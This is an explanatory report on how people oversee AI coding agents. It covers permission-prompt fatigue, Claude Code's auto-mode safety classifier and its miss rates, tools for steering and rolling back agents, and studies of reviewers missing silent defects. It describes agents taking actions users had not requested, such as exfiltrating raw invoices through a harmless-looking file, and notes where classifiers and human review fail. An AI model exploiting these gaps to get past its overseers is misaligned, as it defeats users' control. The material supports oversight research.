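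## Do permission prompts still work when there are many of them?

In Claude Code's manual mode, a developer can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. Each prompt is a chance to stop a harmful action, but in tests, people have approved many harmful actions.

### What a prompt shows

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows a typical permission prompt, with a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. Below them are four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no.

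The user has to work out what the command will do. `npm test` runs whatever the project's settings define as its tests. The command is harmless if the shop's tests use a practice database, but if the agent has just changed the settings so that the tests clear the real database first, it deletes the shop's orders, and the prompt looks the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs anything the script contains.

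A permission prompt can look safe when the danger comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

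One study tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
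| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as with the short description and found the work more demanding. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes.

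### Why people stop reading

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who spends 33 seconds on each will work for more than nine hours to reach a dangerous one, and may approve it anyway. Approving everything at once would be the right decision 999 times and save most of a working day, so developers who do this are unlikely to learn from experience to slow down.

Rarity also makes dangerous items harder to notice. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, find that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the prevalence effect. Approving commands is a different task, but it also has long runs of harmless items.

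Hossain and colleagues cite research on computer warnings with similar results. In these studies, few phone users paid attention to permission screens when installing apps, and people accepted consent requests by habit because the requests looked familiar. Developers usually call this approval fatigue.

Some developers say they approve permission requests without reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every 10 seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

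These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be worse. But the same survey suggests that people don't treat all prompts alike. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. This extra attention helps when the prompt makes the risk visible, but a request to run `npm test` doesn't.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar pattern among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The share they approved rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people did not rise. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality, and better code would also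 have led to more approvals and fewer comments.

### Anthropic's figures

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93% in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users had already either turned permission checks off at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

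In a more direct test, a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier, an AI model that judges whether an action is safe enough to run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

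Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused six that the classifier allowed.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People refused only 5.2% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked, perhaps because the missed commands looked less alarming.

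Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with habituation, but tiredness could also cause it, as could a difference between the testers who had long sessions and those who had short ones. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group or explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared.

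### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and its post announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a tester who approved a command that would wipe a practice environment may have seen the danger and not cared. The shop's developer would have a strong reason to protect the real orders. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

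People did better in two independent experiments. With the short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, which took them about 11 minutes on average. (This is not the Yan who worked on VibeTrace.) The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action refused about 60% of those seven.

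Unwanted requests made up half of all requests in the first of these experiments and more than a third in the second, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The prevalence effect would therefore predict the higher refusal rates in those two experiments, though the people and the requests also differed. No independent group appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers refuse dangerous commands in their own work. But the classifier, at 89%, would probably still stop more dangerous commands than hurried developers would, even if they refused two or three times as many as the testers did.

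A classifier that blocked every action would have a 100% blocking rate, so the false-alarm rate matters too. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the tester experiment. In March, it tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday use, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The same version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found much higher error rates among the actions the classifier reviewed, with 31.9% false alarms and 70.3% misses.

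Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Nobody assigned those users to a mode at random, and people tend to choose manual approval when the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's blog, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when a session can change live systems. Anthropic recommends this. If many users follow the advice, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions simply because those sessions contain more opportunities for them.

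### What the user does when software approves

By late November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes the order in which auto mode checks an action. The user's own rules usually come first and can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt. Most file reads and most edits inside the project folder then go ahead without review. A classifier judges most of what remains, including many commands and network requests.

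The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. A person reading a prompt lacks this protection, because the agent wrote the reassuring words "Run the test suite."

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and ordinary prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

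The user therefore makes more of the decisions in advance. If the shop's developer writes "don't push", meaning the agent shouldn't upload its changes to the shared code, the classifier treats this as a limit until the developer lifts it. Anthropic warns that such a limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, and recommends a written rule for anything that must hold. Loose wording can also lead the classifier to allow too much. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something in the session for the user's consent.

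Users also have more time away from the agent. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode and checks on them when necessary, but he goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Even these customers, whom Anthropic chose to feature, still manually approve actions that affect live systems or other people.

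A prompt that reaches the developer after several blocked actions deserves more attention than an ordinary one. But the developer may have spent the past hour on something else, and has to judge a difficult action without having followed the work that led to it. Bainbridge described a similar problem for operators called in to rescue a plant.

Auto mode can also make the agent ask fewer useful questions. Anthropic notes that it nudges Claude to keep working without asking for clarification. Rounding a yen price to two decimal places isn't the kind of danger the classifier is built to detect, so nothing would block it, and the agent might no longer ask whether the rounding was right.

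### Fewer prompts, riskier prompts or whole plans

The simplest way to reduce prompts is to let people approve a type of action permanently. This works badly if people use the option just to make the prompt go away, as 13 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they did. Only three said they read prompts carefully. In that study, the usual "always allow" button gave unrestricted use of a tool, such as writing files anywhere. The study also tested an alternative that limited each permission to a specific boundary, such as one folder, so that a careless click allowed less.

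Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the person may just be tired. A correctly configured sandbox avoids this problem by limiting what any action can reach.

Yan's study compared three ways of deciding which actions to allow. People in one group had to approve each action themselves. For another group, an AI model let some actions through and asked the person about the rest. A third group set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

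| Who decided | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A model, then the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s, including setting the rules |

The rules did worst, mainly because few of them allowed or blocked an action outright. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. Some approved actions they had earlier said they would never want the assistant to take. This group felt just as much in control as the others, and Yan couldn't establish why it approved more.

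In the group with the model, filtering worked much like ranking prompts by risk. The model let eight harmless actions through and showed people the other ten, including all seven that the user hadn't requested. This saved time, but people blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions than those who saw all 18, even though seven of their ten prompts needed a refusal.

However, the prompts in that study described each action neutrally and gave no reason for singling it out. Filtering also leaves time for better prompts. If the shop's developer has to answer only five prompts out of 100, at 33 seconds each, the total is less than three minutes, so the software could show the consequences every time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that ranking by risk was the only approach said to offer both few interruptions and strong security, and that no product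 it examined in this area had adopted it. Nobody has tested developers at work with both filtering and a clear statement of consequences.

In Claude Code's plan mode, users judge a whole plan before the agent edits any code. The agent reads files and proposes its changes, and the user can then approve the plan and let auto mode take over, approve it but check each edit, or send it back. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests.

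The two rates don't measure how well people catch mistakes. A user may reject a plan only to have something added, and plans may contain more to object to than commands do. Still, users are clearly not approving plans by reflex. A plan comes up about once per task, describes the work in ordinary language, and concerns something the user knows about, which is what they wanted done. It is also easy to change because the agent hasn't edited anything yet.

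A plan for the discount repair might read: "Round prices to two decimal places in `discount.js`, then run the tests." A developer who remembers the customers in Japan could reject it in a few seconds. A developer who saw only prompts for commands would be much less likely to notice the mistake, because running the tests is harmless. But the developer couldn't have learned from the plan that the agent would later change the price a test expected, because that test hadn't failed yet.

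## How can a person redirect work that is already under way?

Some mistakes become apparent only after the user has approved a plan and the agent has spent half an hour working from it. The user can correct the agent in several ways, which differ in how much finished work they discard and what information the agent retains.

### A wrong assumption found late

Suppose the online shop's developer asks an agent to set up a 10% sale:

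```
Minute 3    Assumes that all prices have two decimal places
Minute 10   Writes the code that calculates sale prices
Minute 18   Adds a sale banner to the front page
Minute 25   Saves the sale prices in the live database
Minute 32   Emails the sale prices to 200 customers
Minute 40   Developer sees an item priced at 899.10 yen
```

The calculation, the saved prices and the emails all depend on the mistake at minute 3. The banner doesn't, so the developer wants to keep it.

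The table shows what each control would do, though details vary between products. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's history and files at one moment. A *branch* is a second version of the work that starts from an earlier moment and keeps the first version available.

| Control | What the agent remembers | What the control undoes | What still needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the plan at the start | The request and anything it read while planning | Nothing, because work hasn't begun | Nothing |
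| Send a message at minute 40 | Everything, including the wrong assumption | Nothing | Code, database, emails |
| Pause at minute 40 | Everything | Nothing | Code, database, emails |
| Edit the step at minute 3 | Events up to minute 3, with the assumption corrected | Later changes to files, which the agent makes again | Database, emails |
| Return to a checkpoint just before minute 3 | Events up to the checkpoint | Later changes to files, including the banner | Database, emails |
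| Branch from just before minute 3 | In the new branch, events up to that point | Nothing in the first version | Database, emails |
| Stop at minute 40 | Everything, if the user resumes the session | Nothing | Code, database, emails |

Going back, which looks like the cleanest repair, would leave the agent with no record of the emails, so it might send them again. Sending a message instead would preserve the agent's record of what it has done and let it keep the banner. However, its history would also contain more than half an hour of work based on two decimal places, and only one late message contradicting it.

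The developer should probably pause first, so no more emails go out. They could then start a branch, copy the banner across, and tell the agent about the yen prices, the emails and the database.

### Changing the plan or interrupting the run

Correcting the mistake before any work began would have been easiest. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system that operates a browser and allows this kind of early correction. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then lists its proposed steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and the agent starts only when the user accepts the plan.

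Twelve people tried Magentic-UI on the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks described earlier. Seven of them edited plans before the agent started, usually to add their own preferences.

A plan helps only if it includes the mistaken assumption and the user recognises the mistake. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled people.

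Users may also not know what they want until they see a result. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of another spreadsheet agent, therefore records when users mention each requirement: unprompted, in reply to a question, after seeing a plan, or only after seeing the agent's edits. Some people skip the plan altogether. Vonk (2026) describes dropping plan mode in June and moving everything into auto mode in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*.

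A user can send a message to a running agent, but the agent may not act on it immediately. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for developers who build teams of agents that work by messaging each other. In AGDebugger, a new message from the user goes to the end of a queue. If the shop's agent worked this way, a developer who wrote "don't send the emails" at minute 31 might be too late.

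The agent may also read a message but not follow it properly. Ten of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI changed the plan during a run, with mixed success. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

If an agent is about to do something harmful, pausing it is safer than sending it a message. In Magentic-UI, a user can pause the agent, take over its browser, correct something by hand and let the agent continue. The interface reminds the user to tell the agent about any changes, since it might otherwise continue without taking them into account.

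Magentic-UI also pauses by itself before some actions. The agent can always take actions such as scrolling a page without asking, but it must always ask before actions such as uploading a file. For actions that might have lasting effects, such as clicking a button, a second AI model decides whether to ask.

Such a check could have stopped the shop's agent before minute 32. Four participants wanted a third option besides approving and refusing. The shop's developer might want one too, such as telling the agent to send the emails only to customers who pay in euros.

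People who run agents in a terminal can get some of these controls in a browser. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes software that connects agents such as Claude Code and Codex to a web page, where users can revise a plan, correct a draft email or inspect code before the agent uses it. The paper was presented as a conference demonstration and reports no user study.

### Going back to an earlier step

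AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before it processes each message. The user can rewrite an old message and restart the agents from there. Each restart creates a branch, and a diagram shows the branches side by side so the user can see where they diverge.

The saved state isn't complete. For an agent that browses the web, AGDebugger records the page's address and the agent's scroll position, but not what was happening inside the page or on the website's servers. Epperson and colleagues consider this good enough because the agent looks at the page again before continuing. Like Claude Code's file copies, these checkpoints can't take back a sent email.

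Sabouri and colleagues built Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses after each important step, which is one that changes data or formulas or involves a decision that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations together. People who tried an early version found that very small steps interrupted their work and very large ones were hard to check.

At each pause, Pista shows what it did and why, along with the formula it used and the cells affected. The user can ask a question or correct only that step. If later steps depend on the correction, Pista redoes them in a new branch, and the user can switch between the old and new versions.

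Branches may make people more willing to step in. In the early version, which had no branches, five of eight people hesitated to edit a step because they couldn't predict what else would change. In a later study of 16 people, 15 used the branches, typically three times each. In the Magentic-UI study, four of 12 participants wanted a similar ability to change a completed step and rerun the work from there.

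### How well people steered

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two web research tasks that a team of five agents had failed. One was to find how many times the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 batted that season. The logs were 6,368 and 7,230 words long, which would take about 27 and 30 minutes to read at 238 words a minute.

Six people first had 15 minutes to look for the errors in each log. With AGDebugger, they spent about ten of those minutes reading before editing anything. They described the errors equally well with a version that lacked the editing tools, although five of the six preferred having them.

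Eight other people then received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen edits made an instruction more specific, five simplified instructions, and five changed the plan. Only two of the eight people succeeded.

Both had edited messages near the start of the run. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading from it. Epperson and colleagues suggest late edits often failed because the model may give more weight to the many earlier messages. Two successes are too few to establish that, but they give the shop's developer a reason to go back to minute 3 instead of adding a correction at minute 40.

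Some sensible corrections failed because people didn't know how the agents worked. For example, they told the browsing agent to visit three websites when it could handle only one task per instruction. A model can also respond differently each time, so people couldn't always tell whether an edit had made a difference. Current models probably follow corrections better than these did.

Each of the 16 people who tested Pista did one spreadsheet task with it and one with an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five parts and was meant to take up to 15 minutes.

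| Average | Ordinary agent | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 50% | 53% |
| Problems found, by the person or the software | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Prompts sent (the paper gives two figures for Pista) | 4.00 | 3.18 or 2.19 |
| Words per prompt | 27.6 | 12.9 |
| Relevant points in explanations of the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

People explained the agent's work in significantly more detail after using Pista, but they completed about the same share of the task. Pista had already explained each step to them, so some may have repeated what they had read. Their prompts were also shorter, which is unsurprising because a person who corrects one step doesn't have to describe the whole task again.

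Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part while the agent works, and that better review afterwards isn't enough. Several participants said that Pista had shown them problems they would otherwise have missed. But the equal completion rates don't support such a strong conclusion, although the study could have been too small to detect a modest improvement. One participant trusted Pista more and so felt less need to check its work thoroughly.

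### How experienced users step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users supervised the agent between late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

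Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, because someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one and so has less need to interrupt. But experienced users may also have been giving Claude harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

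Better models could also explain some of the rise in automatic approval. Cat Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team had delegated more with each new generation of models.

The interruption rate doesn't measure how good the interruptions were. Stopping Claude just before it damages a database counts the same as stopping it when it is doing the right thing. The study doesn't show whether the work improved afterwards, or how many mistakes were not interrupted.

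Many interruptions weren't corrections. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was correcting Claude or supplying missing technical context. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they corrected Claude or gave it missing context in only about 3% of turns.

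### Why a stop button isn't enough

If the shop's developer presses stop at minute 40, no more emails go out, but 200 customers already have the wrong price. The developer could have prevented this only by noticing the problem earlier. To repair it now, they have to trace the price back to the assumption at minute 3 and find a correction that the agent will follow.

An agent's choice is especially hard to notice when it looks reasonable. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysts to evaluate a policy with a coding agent. For each of four decisions about the analysis, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts followed the agent 86% of the time. When they later explained their choices, only 15% of them mentioned the agent in any answer.

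Neither option was wrong, so the analysts weren't missing errors. But a person who doesn't realise they are accepting the agent's judgement has no reason to press stop. Two decimal places would also look reasonable to a developer who wasn't thinking about Japan.

People can also notice a problem and choose not to correct it. One Magentic-UI user saw the agent taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it. Another knew that the agent had found five of the six recipes and thought that was probably good enough, which may well have been true for someone choosing dinner.

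ParallelPilot's users felt much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but hardly better at redirecting it. The reason may be that a working correction is hard to find even when the problem is known. In AGDebugger's second test, six of the eight participants couldn't find one, although they knew that the agents had failed and had a list of the errors.

In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people who knew more about the subject succeeded more often, although experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge.

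The agent can help by asking for clarification. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent won't ask about a choice it is sure of, and the user may not be there to answer.

A Claude Code release on 1 July 2026 gave users about 60 seconds to answer a question before the agent carried on without them, so a developer who had stepped away could have missed the chance to reply. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, calls this a misfeature and describes a fix.

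### Does stepping in cost more than it saves?

An obvious objection is that people delegate work so that they don't have to watch it. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

The fan-out formula shows how much frequent pauses could reduce the number of agents one person can manage. If each agent works alone for 40 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one person could in theory manage about 14 agents (40 ÷ 3 + 1). If each agent instead stops every four minutes for a two-minute check, the number falls to three.

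However, a check can save time if it prevents enough rework. Suppose a plan takes two minutes to read, and in one plan out of ten the developer finds a mistake that would have taken 40 minutes to repair. Reading a plan then takes two minutes and prevents an average of four minutes of repair. Ten two-minute pauses during the run would add 20 minutes, so they would have to prevent another 40-minute repair in half of all runs to break even.

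Mozannar and colleagues' experiment with simulated users suggests that occasional help can make agents much more accurate. They ran Magentic-UI on 162 difficult research questions, with another AI model playing the user. The agents answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a person's written solution for each question. In the second case, they asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

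The comparison exaggerates the value of those requests for help. The simulated user also commented on plans, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agents gave none. Its written solutions often contained the right answer, which could account for much of the improvement. A second simulated user had no written solutions but used a stronger model than the agents did. With its help, the agents answered 42.6% of tasks correctly and asked for help in 4.3%. Both simulated users responded whenever the agents asked, which a person with several sessions open might not do.

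People may also need to step in less as models improve. Anthropic staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded, and the figures don't show whether any of the remaining failures needed a person to step in.

The objection therefore applies to checking every step, but not to checking the plan and any irreversible action. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its service for software developers are irreversible. Six of Magentic-UI's users thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, while others wanted to approve payments and emails. The shop's developer could have stopped the emails at minute 32 with a single check, if the preview had included a price in yen.

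## Do people catch errors when they review finished work?

Reviewing the finished work is the last chance to catch mistakes that people missed in the plan or during the run. Some errors are easy to find because a test fails or the program crashes. Silent defects produce no such signs, and in an experiment on how often people find them, people using a coding agent fixed only 39%.

### Errors that pass the tests

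In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave six short Python programming tasks to each of 36 people who knew at least the basics of the language. For each task, participants read a list of requirements, asked a coding agent to write the code, and decided when it was ready to hand in. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code also had to pass some automatic checks, but the researchers had told participants that these covered only basic behaviour.

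The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. Each person got two tasks with correct code, two with a silent defect that passed the checks, and two with a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

People fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result. They readily found the visible failures, but the comment told them what was wrong and they couldn't hand in the code until it passed. The paper gives no detection rate for visible failures, and no average confidence for those tasks or the tasks with correct code.

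On the silent-defect tasks, people rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4.13 out of 5 on average. Their confidence was hardly lower when they had missed the defect. They rated it 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to separate three meanings of oversight:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the work.
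- *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do to check it, such as reading the code, running a test or asking the agent a question.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect.

People did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but this behavioural oversight often wasn't effective. They spent more of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%), perhaps because they had stopped to think.

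People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.14 when they fixed it and 3.49 when they missed it. A team lead might therefore learn more by asking developers how carefully they checked a change than whether they think it is right.

### One defect and the check that exposes it

In one task, the agent had to total each member's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

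Suppose a member pays €50 and then gets a full refund. The total should be zero, but the defective code gives €50. To find the error, the person had to think to test a refund or notice the mistake while reading the code. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal it, and testing a cancelled charge would not, because the code handled cancelled charges correctly.

Three-quarters of the people who got this task fixed the defect, but other defects were much harder to find.

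| Task | Silent defect | A test that exposes it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | One charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate labels, ignoring capital letters | Separates them again when sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest one | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
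| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first listed reading, not the latest one | Readings in the wrong order | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves members out of their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that only touch | One class starting as another ends | 1 of 12 |

Each test takes a minute or so to run once someone has thought of it. Most of the misses happened before that point:

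| Why the defect remained | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the required checks | 6 |
| They made only general checks, such as running an existing example again or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| They tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

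In the online shop, running the 43 tests again would be a general check. Entering a price in yen would be a specific one.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the gain. They were no more likely to make extra checks than before, but their checks were more often the right ones. Their confidence barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

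A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people.

It is hard to say whether developers at work would do better or worse than 39%. They might do worse because the agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, which gave people more reason to be suspicious than they would have with a good agent, and the prevalence effect suggests that rarer defects would be harder to notice. The tasks were also tiny compared with most real changes, and the defects resembled honest mistakes. Flaws an agent planted deliberately might be harder to find. But developers might do better because, like the testers in Anthropic's dangerous-command experiment, the people in this study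 weren't working on their own projects. One said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more when the stakes were high.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that reviewers need to understand code, which could be a problem if working with agents weakens that understanding.

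*(Im)Paired Programming* tested this with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a game like tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements.

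Each student then answered unannounced questions about their own code. They could now see only the parts of it quoted in the questions.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and labels appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

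Across the four types of question, agent users averaged about 67% and chatbot users 84%. The widest gap matters least for review, because people recognise code they have typed and a reviewer can look at the code anyway. The gap on questions about what a piece of code is for is more worrying, since students had the extract in front of them. Predicting the effect of a change is probably closest to what a reviewer does, and the two groups did equally well on it, though the researchers suggest that those questions may have been too easy.

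Agent users who looked at changes more closely tended to understand more. The seven who at least sometimes accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%, which was still below the chatbot users' average. The 20 who used the "accept all" button averaged 66%, and the six who sometimes just sent their next request, which accepted the changes automatically, averaged 62%. Some students were in more than one group. The file-by-file reviewers had also done better on a quiz before the task, so they may simply have been better programmers, although the pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for quiz scores.

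Agent users also had more code to understand. Their main program file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, partly because their pages did more. Students whose code was shorter and had fewer comments tended to understand it better, but some students found comments helpful for working out where to add a new feature. One of them said the comments didn't make up for not having reviewed the code fully.

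Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their page with only the chatbot to help. Agent users started with better pages but did not do significantly better. In the researchers' statistical model, the better starting point added about 18 percentage points to their results, and their weaker understanding subtracted about 20. These are correlations, and the study used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. A developer with a current agent might ask it to add the features, so this finding matters more for someone who has to judge whether the agent added them correctly.

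### How developers review agents' work

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so some complaints about agents' mistakes may be out of date.

The developers described four forms of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits and wrote standing instructions (*a priori control*). They worked out a plan with the agent and broke large tasks into small ones (*co-planning*). They rarely watched it work (*real-time monitoring*), perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. They talked most about checking the result afterwards (*post hoc review*).

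Reviewing finished code took a lot of effort because the code was unfamiliar. One developer said, "It's not your code you're reviewing, it's somebody else's," and compared it to reading another person's handwriting. Another wanted to change something very small, like a font size, and spent quite a while working out how the code was organised.

Some developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others too. Reviewing a 200-line change and then three rounds of corrections could mean reading 800 lines.

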